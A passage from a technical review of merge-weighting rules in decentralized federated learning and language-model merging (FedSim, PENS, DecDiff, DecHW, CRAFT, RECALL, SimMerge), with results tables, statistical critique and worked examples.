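| | Cosine of changes | 58.81 ± 0.88 | 58.13 ± 0.75 | −0.68 |
| | Cosine of parameters | 59.14 ± 1.62 | 59.66 ± 1.02 | +0.52 |
| Five pairs of classes | Inverse loss | 84.94 ± 0.53 | 85.80 ± 0.20 | +0.86 |
| | Euclidean distance | 84.04 ± 0.63 | 84.06 ± 0.31 | +0.02 |
| | Cosine of changes | 86.22 ± 0.17 | 86.00 ± 0.32 | −0.22 |
| | Cosine of parameters | 85.85 ± 0.20 | 85.66 ± 0.36 | −0.19 |
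| Digits or clothes | Inverse loss | 89.83 ± 0.22 | 90.67 ± 0.07 | +0.84 |
| | Euclidean distance | 90.49 ± 0.12 | 90.80 ± 0.11 | +0.31 |
| | Cosine of changes | 91.14 ± 0.17 | 90.72 ± 0.24 | −0.42 |
| | Cosine of parameters | 91.03 ± 0.23 | 90.62 ± 0.17 | −0.41 |
| Rotated clothes | Inverse loss | 84.83 ± 0.14 | 85.08 ± 0.26 | +0.25 |
| | Euclidean distance | 84.17 ± 0.21 | 84.16 ± 0.01 | −0.01 |
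| | Cosine of changes | 84.87 ± 0.29 | 83.32 ± 0.58 | −1.55 |
| | Cosine of parameters | 85.04 ± 0.13 | 84.82 ± 0.42 | −0.22 |

FedSim was better in 6 comparisons and worse in 10, and the average change was −0.2 percentage points. With three runs per method, most of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and only three pass the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary t-test on these means and spreads. They are the two gains on digits or clothes, with the inverse loss and the Euclidean distance, and the 1.55-point loss on rotated clothes with the cosine of changes. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons. The first version of the paper, from September 2024, gave the same averages without the spreads, so readers could not run this test.

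FedSim raised accuracy on average only with the inverse loss as its score, by 0.35 points over the four tasks. Clients using this score also picked foreign peers most often in the synthetic task. On digits or clothes, clients that picked peers by inverse loss and averaged equally reached 89.83% accuracy, compared with 90.53% for clients that picked at random. FedSim only raised their accuracy to about the level of Random.

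### Groups hidden in the averages

An average over all clients can hide forgetting in the clients most at risk of it. In the rotated-clothes task, the groups see clothes rotated by 0, 10, 180 and 350 degrees. The accuracies above weight every client equally, so a group of 70 counts more than three times as much as a group of 20. The group of 20 is probably the one with upside-down pictures, because the 2022 study used those group sizes and Random did worst on the upside-down pictures, at 79.5% compared with 85.2% for Oracle.

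| Score | Change in group of 70 | Change in group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse loss | +0.02 | +0.99 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.17 | +0.70 |
| Cosine of parameters | −0.57 | +1.08 |
| Cosine of changes | −0.29 | −6.66 |

With three of the four similarity scores, FedSim helped the group whose data differed most and had little effect on the majority or made it slightly worse. With the cosine of parameters, the overall average fell slightly as a result, although the clients that most needed protection gained about a point. The study reports no standard deviations for individual groups, so the gains could be partly chance, but they fit the expected effect of similarity weights.

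With the cosine of changes, FedSim lowered the same group's accuracy from 83.7% to 77.0%, which is worse than with random merging. This group accounts for most of the 1.55-point drop in the average. The researchers don't explain the drop. The scores may have been close to zero or negative in some rounds, which would make FedSim's merge weights erratic, but the study doesn't test this.

FedSim's effect on accuracy also varied between groups on the five pairs of classes. With the inverse loss, it raised accuracy by 2.8 and 2.9 points in two groups and 0.5 in a third, and lowered it by 0.8 and 1.1 in the other two. The average gain was 0.86 points, but a client could reasonably expect a larger change without knowing whether its accuracy would rise or fall.

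### A smaller network

The researchers repeated the test on digits or clothes with a single-hidden-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler kind of network. Random reached 88.14%, Oracle 89.87% and Local 81.20%.

| Score | FedAvg | FedSim | Change | Change with the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse loss | 89.07% | 88.38% | −0.69 | +0.84 |
| Euclidean distance | 88.28% | 88.77% | +0.49 | +0.31 |
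| Cosine of changes | 89.13% | 88.75% | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Cosine of parameters | 89.27% | 89.02% | −0.25 | −0.41 |

Three of the four scores gave similar changes in both networks, so those changes are less likely to be due to chance alone. The fourth, inverse loss, gave the clearest gain in any image task with the convolutional network but the largest drop in this test with the MLP. The clients had the same kind of data in both cases, so the benefit of weighting by loss seems to depend on the model as well as on the data shift.

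### Why FedSim sometimes hurts

Listo Zec, Hagander and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how well the scores separate the groups. FedSim helps when the selection includes peers from another data distribution, because it reduces their influence. But when nearly all the selected peers are good, FedSim can only hurt, by giving some of them too little weight.

The results on five pairs of classes and on digits or clothes mostly fit this explanation. With the convolutional network, FedSim helped or made no difference with the two scores that did worst under FedAvg (inverse loss and Euclidean distance), and it slightly hurt the two cosine scores. The results on the synthetic task also fit. But on rotated clothes, selection by Euclidean distance worked worst, and FedSim left the average unchanged. On animals or vehicles, Euclidean distance did no better than Random under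 FedAvg, and FedSim made it 1.81 points worse. Weighting peers by a score that can't identify the good ones doesn't work well, so FedSim needs a score that is informative but still lets some foreign peers through.

The cost of underweighting good peers also depends on how unequal the weights are. Suppose that a client merges with five peers from its own group and that all six models are equally noisy. With equal weights, the merged model keeps $1/6$, or 17%, of the noise variance. If one peer scores 0.2 and the others 0.1, the client's own model also gets 0.2, and the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and four times 0.125. The share of the variance that remains is

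$$2\times0.25^2+4\times0.125^2=0.1875$$

That is only slightly worse than 17%. If the other four score 0.02 instead of 0.1, it rises to 35%. So scores must differ by a large factor among equally good peers before FedSim does much harm. Cosines near 1 can't differ that much, but cosines near zero could differ by a factor of ten through noise alone, for example between networks that started from different random parameters.

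The settings for peer selection raise another doubt. On digits or clothes, the researchers chose $\tau = 1$ for the cosine of changes under FedAvg. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at this setting a client is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to pick its most similar peer as its least similar one. With 49 peers from its own group and 50 foreign ones, its first pick is foreign at least 12% of the time, or at least 27% if no cosine is negative. Clients still reached 91.14%, close to Oracle's 91.62%. So they must have picked some foreign peers in this task, and those peers seem to have done little damage. Near-perfect selection therefore can't explain the 0.42 points that FedSim lost there, but chance might.

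The researchers tuned $\tau$ separately for FedAvg and FedSim, so most comparisons changed the choice of peers as well as the merge weights. For example, for rotated clothes with the cosine scores, $\tau$ was 2000 under FedAvg and 300 under FedSim. Separate tuning is fair because each method gets its best setting, but it obscures the effect of the weights alone. Among the 16 comparisons, $\tau$ was the same in three: the cosine of parameters on animals or vehicles, and the inverse loss on five pairs of classes and on digits or clothes. FedSim was better in all three, by 0.52, 0.86 and 0.84 points. Three results are too few to conclude that similarity weights help when nothing else changes, but they suggest that the overall count of 6 to 10 may understate how well the weighting works.

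### The pre-trained network

For CIFAR-100, 52 clients started from a pre-trained ResNet18, and the researchers divided the classes among three groups by type. They ran this test only with FedAvg because training so many larger models would take a lot of computation.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Local | 29.49 ± 0.03% |
| Cosine of changes | 53.87 ± 0.72% |
| Inverse loss | 54.23 ± 0.21% |
| Cosine of parameters | 54.54 ± 0.04% |
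| Random | 54.88 ± 0.27% |
| Euclidean distance | 55.53 ± 0.57% |
| Oracle | 56.37 ± 0.17% |

Merging raised accuracy by about 25 points, and the choice of peers made little difference. Three of the four scores were too uniform to distinguish the groups, and choosing peers by them was slightly worse than choosing at random. Only the Euclidean distance separated the groups, although under FedAvg it had been the weakest score on the five pairs of classes and on rotated clothes.

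With the inverse loss and the cosine scores, FedSim would have been almost the same as FedAvg, because nearly uniform scores give nearly equal merge weights. The Euclidean distance might have given useful weights. Outside research on decentralized learning, people normally merge models that share a pre-trained start. This setting is the closest in the study to that practice, so the missing runs leave a significant gap.

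### What the experiments leave untested

FedSim was only applied to peers that a similarity score had already chosen. The most direct test of its purpose would be to apply it to randomly chosen peers, which regularly include models from other data distributions. The Random baseline used equal weights, so it's unknown how much FedSim would have reduced the baseline's loss of 1494.84 in the synthetic task. The study also never lets a client keep more of its own model than FedSim's rule allows, which would be the simplest protection when every sampled peer comes from another distribution.

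None of the results compares a client's accuracy just before a merge with its accuracy just after. The figures show final accuracy or loss, which clients merged with which, and how the results depend on $\tau$, the amount of data and the number of peers. The claim that FedAvg can cause catastrophic forgetting after a merge with a foreign model therefore rests on the researchers' description of what they observed. The high final losses they report under concept shift make the claim very plausible, because averaging models with conflicting parameters must do damage there. In the image tasks, slower learning could also explain the lower final accuracy.

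Early stopping may also hide some of the forgetting. Clients that have stopped no longer merge, so bad merges late in training would affect only the clients that are still learning.

The setting is also simpler than most real networks because every client can reach every other client and all of them finish each round together. *Chisme* (2025), a later method for decentralized learning, lists the need for synchronous clients as a weakness of this approach. If clients ran at different speeds, they would receive models with different amounts of training, and undertrained peers would be more common than in these tests.

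Finally, every client had at least four peers with exactly its own data distribution. The study therefore didn't test clients without such peers, which would depend most on the merge weights because they can't solve their problem by choosing the right peers.

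## Other weighting rules, from small networks to language models

FedSim computes each peer's merge weight from a single similarity score, and in the image tasks this did no better on average than equal weights. Other researchers have tried steeper functions of similarity, limits on how far one merge can move a model, and separate merge weights for each layer or parameter. A comparison with a plain average of the same models is needed to tell whether a gain comes from such a rule or from better peers or better training.

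### Choosing peers by loss

Performance-Based Neighbor Selection (PENS), from 2021, changes only the choice of peers and keeps equal weights in all merges. For the first 200 rounds, each client collects ten models from random peers, computes each one's loss on its own training data and merges the two with the lowest loss. It then lists the peers it picked more often than expected by chance, which means more than four times when there are 99 peers. From then on, it exchanges models only with those peers.

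*Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* tested PENS on 100 clients whose photos differed only in how far they were rotated. Each client had 400 CIFAR-10 photos or 500 pictures of clothes, and the scores are averages over four runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, two rotations | CIFAR-10, four rotations | Clothes, two rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 33.4% | 33.4% | 74.4% |
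| Random | 54.7% | 49.3% | 83.7% |
| PENS | 57.8% | 53.4% | 84.7% |
| Oracle | 58.1% | 53.2% | 84.9% |

PENS beat random peers by 1 to 4 percentage points, and its difference from Oracle was small enough to be due to chance. Part of its lead over random peers may come from longer training, because PENS clients ran 200 selection rounds in addition to the 333 rounds allowed to every method.

In the CIFAR-10 test with two rotations, 99.7% of the listed peers came from the client's own group, but the lists covered only 71% of that group. If clients had picked evenly among the 49 peers in their group, each peer would have been picked about eight times and roughly 91% would have been listed. So clients picked some suitable peers more often than others, probably those with better models. When clients kept too few of the models they sampled, PENS ended up choosing the same few peers every time.

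This is the main difference between choosing by loss and choosing by similarity. In the one-slope example, suppose a client's true slope is 1 and its model has reached 0.5, for a loss of 8.3. One peer shares the client's distribution but has reached only 0.2, so its model has a loss of 21.3 on the client's data. Another peer has a true slope of 0.8 and has learned it exactly, so its model has a loss of 1.3 on the client's data. A client that chooses by loss picks the second peer. An equal merge with that peer lowers the client's loss to 4.1, while an equal merge with the first raises it to 14.1. But once the first peer has finished training, its loss on the client's data is zero, and it is the better partner.

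Decentralized Adaptive Clustering, published in 2022 by a group that included two of the PENS researchers, reverses the PENS test by running the client's model on the peer's data. An undertrained peer can therefore score well if its data is similar to the client's. The method also selects peers by probability instead of from a fixed list, so a client can return to a peer it passed over earlier. Like PENS, it gives equal merge weights to clients with equally many photos.

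### A steeper function of similarity

FedSim gives peers with cosine scores of 0.95 and 0.90 almost the same merge weight. *Chisme* puts the cosine through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1:

$$\omega_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma S_j+\lambda}}$$

Here $S_j$ is the cosine similarity between the client's change and peer $j$'s, $\sigma$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\lambda$ shifts it. The client weights each model by $\omega_j$ times the peer's number of examples. (In two places the paper prints a minus sign after the 1 in the denominator, which would give dissimilar peers negative merge weights.) With the settings used for two of the three tasks, $\sigma=10$ and $\lambda=0$, the values are:

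| Cosine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega$ | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

A peer whose change points away from the client's therefore gets almost no weight, which raw cosines cannot do safely. But cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 both give values above 0.999. Since $\lambda$ must lie between −1 and 1, it can shift the curve's midpoint by at most 0.1 when $\sigma=10$. The rule separates groups only if their cosines fall on different sides of zero.

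The score also depends on the peer's parameters before the round, because *Chisme* measures both models' changes from the client's own earlier parameters. Suppose the client moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the peer moves from (−2, 3) to (−1, 3). Both moved by (1, 0), but the peer's change from the client's starting point is (−1, 3), so the cosine is −0.32 and the peer's $\omega$ is only 0.04.

The experiments used 50 devices that started from identical parameters. In two of the three tasks, groups of devices had different pairs of labels swapped. This is concept shift, the setting where FedSim also had its clearest gains. In the third task, each device had one person's handwriting. Each device weighted every model its neighbours sent, without selecting peers first, so these runs come close to the test the FedSim study left out.

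On the same networks, the synchronous version of the method beat averaging models in proportion to each device's data in every task, and its lead grew when devices had fewer or less reliable links. The gossip version, which merges models one at a time as they arrive, did about as well as ordinary gossip when every device had a reliable link to every other, and better otherwise. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give numbers for the size of the gains. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10, where devices collaborated so little towards the end that they nearly overfitted their own data.

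### Limiting how far a merge can move a model

DecDiff, the rule that Valerio and colleagues proposed against the collapse at the first merge, ignores similarity of data. It first averages the neighbours' models, without the client's own, into $\bar\theta$. Then it moves the client's model towards that average:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\frac{\bar\theta-\theta_i}{d+s},\qquad d=\lVert\bar\theta-\theta_i\rVert$$

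The distance $d$ is the length of the vector $\bar\theta-\theta_i$, so the move has length

$$\frac{d}{d+s}$$

This is always below 1, because $s$ is at least 1. However far away the neighbours are, one merge moves the model by less than one unit. The formula is also an ordinary merge in which the neighbours' combined merge weight is $1/(d+s)$. With $s=1$, the value in the experiments:

| Distance to the neighbours' average | Neighbours' merge weight | Length of the move |
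|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Valerio and colleagues describe the merge as working layer by layer. If so, the limit applies to each layer, and a network with four layers can move by up to 2 units in total. The effect of a move of a given length depends on the network. For example, a move of length 1 spread over a million parameters changes a typical parameter by 0.001.

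For the two courier networks with swapped units, which are 2.83 apart, the rule gives the other network a merge weight of 0.26, and the merged loss is 9.1, compared with 33.3 for equal averaging. In the one-slope example, a client at 1 whose neighbours average −1 moves to 0.33, with a loss of 14.8 instead of 33.3. The rule reduces the damage in both cases, but it gives a distant neighbour the same low weight whether that neighbour has different data, too little training or a different order of units. The rule also limits only how far a model moves in each merge, so the model can still move a long way over many merges.

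The main test used 50 nodes, each with about ten neighbours and its own random initialisation. One node typically held most of the images of a class, though every node had a few of each class. The test images covered all classes. "Plain averaging" weights each model by its amount of training data. The last row adds softened labels to local training, which Valerio and colleagues call a virtual teacher.

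| Method | Digits | Clothes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 64.7% | 75.9% | 46.5% |
| Plain averaging | 90.7% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| DecDiff rule only | 93.7% | 88.4% | 82.1% |
| DecDiff with softened labels | 95.3% | 89.0% | 86.5% |

All three merging methods used the same neighbours, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting rule. The rule alone gained 3.0 points on digits and nothing on clothes, and lost 0.9 points on letters. Chance may explain part of these differences, since the 95% confidence intervals for plain averaging are about ±2.5 points on digits and ±2.8 on letters. Most of the full method's advantage on letters comes from the softened labels, which are not part of the merging.

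DecDiff did speed up early training. On digits, nodes using DecDiff took 53 rounds to reach half the accuracy of a model trained on all the data in one place, compared with 97 under plain averaging. On letters, however, they took 567 rounds to reach 90% of such a model's accuracy, compared with 371 under plain averaging.

In a later study, some of the same researchers retested DecDiff without softened labels on digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, each at three levels of label skew. DecDiff was worse than plain averaging in four of the nine settings, by up to 4.6 points. It was better in the other five, including all three with the strongest skew, but always by less than one point.

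### Networks that change over time

The devices in these tests exchange models at regular intervals over fixed links, whereas phones and vehicles meet irregularly. *Decentralised Federated Learning over Temporal Networks* (Badie-Modiri, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) works out how a change in one model spreads through a network with irregular meetings. When two devices average their models, each new model is half the device's own and half the other's. If device A meets B and then C, A's model becomes one quarter its own, one quarter B's and half C's. Any device's share in A's model therefore equals the probability that a random walk starting at A and going backwards in time ends at that device, if the walk crosses over or stays with equal probability at each meeting.

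DecDiff follows the same pattern once models are close. If $d$ is much smaller than $s$, then $1/(d+s)$ is nearly $1/s$, and the rule becomes

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}\approx\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)\theta_i+\frac1s\,\bar\theta$$

This is a weighted average with fixed weights, so changes spread as they do under plain averaging, but faster or slower by a constant factor. At $s=1$, the client almost entirely replaces its own model with the neighbours' average. The limit on movement therefore doesn't protect the client from a nearby model with harmful parameters.

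In simulations with plain averaging, models mixed more slowly when devices linked only to nearby devices, when meetings came in bursts, and when a meeting between two devices made them more likely to meet again. In real contact networks, mixing could be tens to more than a hundred times slower than in a randomized network with the same numbers of devices, links and meetings. Tests on random graphs with regular rounds, like those of DecDiff, probably make decentralized learning look faster than it would be among real devices.

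Slow mixing also leaves models far apart for longer, and the approximation for DecDiff doesn't cover that case. At a distance of 99 units, one meeting closes only 1% of the gap. If two devices rarely meet, the limit that prevents a collapse could also keep them from learning much from each other.

### A merge weight for every parameter

A single merge weight reduces a peer's useful and harmful parameters alike. Ahmad, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *DecHW*, give each parameter its own weights, based on the curvature of the loss. Curvature is the second derivative, and it measures how sharply the loss bends as one parameter changes. A high value suggests that the parameter matters for that client's data. If $h_{j,n}$ is the curvature for client $j$ and parameter $n$, the merge weight is

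$$p_{j,n}=\frac{h_{j,n}}{\sum_k h_{k,n}}$$

The sum covers the client and its neighbours. DecHW estimates the curvatures from first derivatives, rescales them so that each client's curvatures have the same overall size, and adds them up over the rounds. If no client's loss is sensitive to a parameter, DecHW weights each client in proportion to its amount of data instead.

Weighting by curvature could help preserve unshared knowledge. Suppose training raised a parameter by 0.6 in only one of six models, and the curvature there is five times as high for that model as for each of the others. Its merge weight is then 5/10, so the merged parameter rises by 0.3, compared with 0.1 under an equal average. But this weighting doesn't help with conflicting answers. In the one-slope example, both clients' losses have a curvature of 66.7, so both models get a weight of one half and the merged slope is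 still 0.

Ahmad and colleagues used 50 devices on a random graph, with separate starts and 1,000 rounds. In the table, a smaller skew parameter means more uneven labels, and the baseline is again averaging in proportion to data over the same neighbours:

| Task | Skew parameter | Plain averaging | DecHW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Digits | 0.2 | 88.1% | 93.9% |
| Clothes | 1 | 81.5% | 83.3% |
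| Clothes | 0.2 | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 51.3% | 54.4% |

DecHW was better in all nine settings, including those with a middle level of skew, by 2.9 points on average. For the most uneven CIFAR-10 test, the printed standard deviations are 0.027 for plain averaging and 0.020 for DecHW. These are probably fractions, which would make them 2.7 and 2.0 points, similar in size to the gain. The difference in speed was larger, as DecHW needed 59 rounds to reach half the best accuracy in that test and plain averaging needed 218.

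Devices have to send the curvatures along with the parameters, which doubles the traffic. But when the devices stopped sending curvatures after 30 of the 1,000 rounds, accuracy was nearly the same and the extra traffic fell to about 3%. The benefit seems to arise at the start, when networks with different starting parameters are first merged. Plain averaging also converged much faster when all the devices started from the same parameters, so a common start might bring some of the same gain without curvatures.

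### Correcting conflicts instead of lowering weights

*CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026), which runs on a server that trains one shared model, keeps every client's influence and looks for a merged change that suits them all. The merged change conflicts with a client's own change when their dot product is negative, because the shared model then moves, to a first approximation, in a direction that raises that client's loss.

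For example, let two clients with equal amounts of data change two parameters by (4, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). FedAvg gives (1.7, 0.4). Its dot product with the second client's change is −0.7, so the second client loses. CRAFT rescales each client's change to length 1, calls it $u_i$, and requires the merged change $g$ to satisfy

$$u_i\cdot g=\rho_i \quad\text{for every participating client } i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the client's share of the data. Here both shares are 0.5, and the solution is $g=(0.5,\,1)$, which helps both clients. With many more parameters than clients, there are infinitely many solutions. CRAFT takes the one closest to the previous round's change, rescaled to length 1, and it solves the problem separately for each layer.

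CRAFT can resolve a conflict only if some merged change would help every client. In the one-slope example, no such change exists when the two clients' changes point in exactly opposite directions, and CRAFT's formula gives a change of zero. Aggregation forgetting can also occur when the condition is met, because the condition compares the new shared model with the old one, and a client may still do worse with the new shared model than with the model it has just trained itself.

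In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 1,000 clients had very uneven labels and 100 took part in each round. The handwriting task had 1,000 clients with 10 per round. The scores are the shared model's accuracy per client:

| Method | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst tenth of clients | Handwriting, mean | Handwriting, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.6% | 1.5% | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| CRAFT | 80.6% | 47.9% | 70.6% | 47.4% |

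These gains are much larger than any from similarity weights, but several modifications contribute to them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 69.8% without the previous round's change, 46.2% without treating layers separately, and 52.5% without either. Reusing the previous change resembles momentum, a common way to speed up training, and FedAvg with momentum reached 46.3%. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 500 rounds, so some of FedAvg's deficit may be due to slow learning.

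CRAFT can also help a client that wants a model for its own data. In Ditto, each client trains a personal model that it keeps close to the shared one. Replacing Ditto's averaging step with CRAFT raised accuracy by an average of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms.

### Similarity layer by layer in language models

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, merge fine-tuned language models with different weights for each layer. They run 20 typical examples per layer from the newest model's task through all the models and record each layer's internal values, which they call representations. The similarity between the newest model and another is

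$$S=\text{mean of } e^{-\lVert r-r'\rVert^2/2}$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the two models' representations of the same example. A softmax over these scores then gives the layer's merge weights.

The similarity scores lie between 0 and 1, and the newest model has a score of 1 with itself. If it is merged with only one partner, the partner's weight lies between $1/(1+e)\approx 0.27$ and 0.5, however different the two models are. Like FedSim, RECALL therefore can't exclude a bad partner.

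The study does include poorly performing partners. It fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on five tasks and merged each copy with the original model, which is weak on some of them. The scores below are for the copy's own task:

| Task | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Equal average | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.0 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.9 | 85.5 | 80.9 | 84.9 |
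| English-to-French translation | 9.6 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| Reading exams | 50.1 | 85.7 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| Medical exams | 35.9 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

Merging lowered the copy's score by an average of 4.6 points with equal weights and 2.2 points with RECALL. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the weights. But RECALL never gives the copy less than half the weight, and a fixed weight of 0.35 for the original model might do just as well. The study doesn't include that comparison.

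The results are erratic when the fine-tuned copy is the weak partner. The original model scores 88.0 on film reviews and the medical copy scores 9.9. Their equal average scored 0.1 and RECALL's merge scored 70.3. With the reading-exam copy, which scores 18.2 on film reviews, the equal average scored 47.4 and RECALL scored 34.9. The improvement in the medical case can't come from giving the weak partner less weight, since RECALL gives it at least half. Guessing would score about 50 because the task has only two labels, so scores near zero probably mean the model no longer answers in the expected form. A small change in the parameters may be enough to restore that form.

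When all five copies were merged without the original model, RECALL averaged 62.8 over the five tasks and equal weights averaged 59.8. RECALL was better on three tasks and worse on two, with the largest gain on questions about a passage. The choice of similarity measure mattered more than whether the models were weighted unequally. Four other measures averaged 57.5, 57.5, 46.5 and 44.7, all below equal weights. As printed, the formulas for the two worst measures grow with the distance between models, so they would give the least similar models the most weight.

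### Predicting which merge will work

*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to choose which models to merge, the order in which to merge them and the merging method, but keeps the merge weight at 0.5 in every step. It bases these choices on a small network that predicts how well a merge will do from measures such as the difference between two models' outputs on unlabelled examples, the distance between their parameters and the cosine similarity of their internal values. The method can be a plain average, an average along an arc instead of a straight line, or TIES.

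All the tests include a poorly performing partner, because each merge combines an expert in the target task with models not fine-tuned for it. The main measure is how much of the gap between the partner's score and the expert's the merged model closes. If the expert scores 80, the partner 40 and the merged model 66, the merged model closes 65% of the gap and scores 14 points below the expert.

The predictor was trained on 240 merges of models with 7 billion parameters and tested on 60 other pairs. Equal averaging closed 41.8% of the gap and SimMerge closed 65.0%, averaged over programming, mathematics, multilingual tasks, and answering with retrieved documents or tools. No single method was reliable across all the tasks. TIES, for example, closed 83.3% of the gap in mathematics but did worse than the weak partner on multilingual tasks. Even with SimMerge, the merged model scored 14.5% below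 the expert on the expert's task, and the shortfall grew to 16.0% with three models and 17.9% with four.

The order of merging is partly a choice of weights. Averaging models $a$ and $b$ and then averaging the result with $c$ gives

$$\tfrac14 a+\tfrac14 b+\tfrac12 c$$

so the last model counts twice as much as each of the others. With the same merging methods in a random order, three-model merges closed between 11 and 47 percentage points less of the gap, depending on the task. Some of that difference may simply come from giving the expert more weight. The same predictor also worked without retraining on models with 111 billion parameters, where it cut the loss relative to the expert to 7.8%, compared with 12.4% for the best fixed method.

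### When dissimilar peers are the useful ones

Lowering the weight of dissimilar peers makes sense when a client's model only has to work on its own distribution, but it can be the wrong choice when the model has to work on every client's data. In the one-slope example, an equal merge has a mean loss of 33.3 over both clients' data. Giving the peer a weight of 0.1 instead cuts the loss on the client's own data to 1.3 but raises the mean to 54.7.

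The DecDiff experiments show how much dissimilar peers can contribute. Each node's own data were heavily skewed, but the test covered all classes. Plain averaging with neighbours beat training alone by 26 points on digits, 12 on clothes and 37 on letters, while DecDiff's merge rule changed accuracy by at most 3 points. Peers with the same skew could not have supplied the classes a node lacked, so some methods, such as DissDL from TU Delft, seek out dissimilar peers.

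The benefit depends on what the client will do with the model. The rotated photos in the PENS experiments are an opposite case, because each client had to recognize only photos with its own rotation. Merging with random peers left the client's model 3.4 points behind Oracle, although half of those peers had photos with that rotation.

A client can look for dissimilar peers without giving them high merge weights. If RECALL's two worst similarity measures did favour the least similar models, the paper unintentionally tested high weights for dissimilar peers, and those measures did 13 to 15 points worse than equal weights. An ability that only one peer has can also be mostly lost in averaging, as the planted shortcuts were, so a client may have to merge with such peers repeatedly, and train in between, to acquire it.
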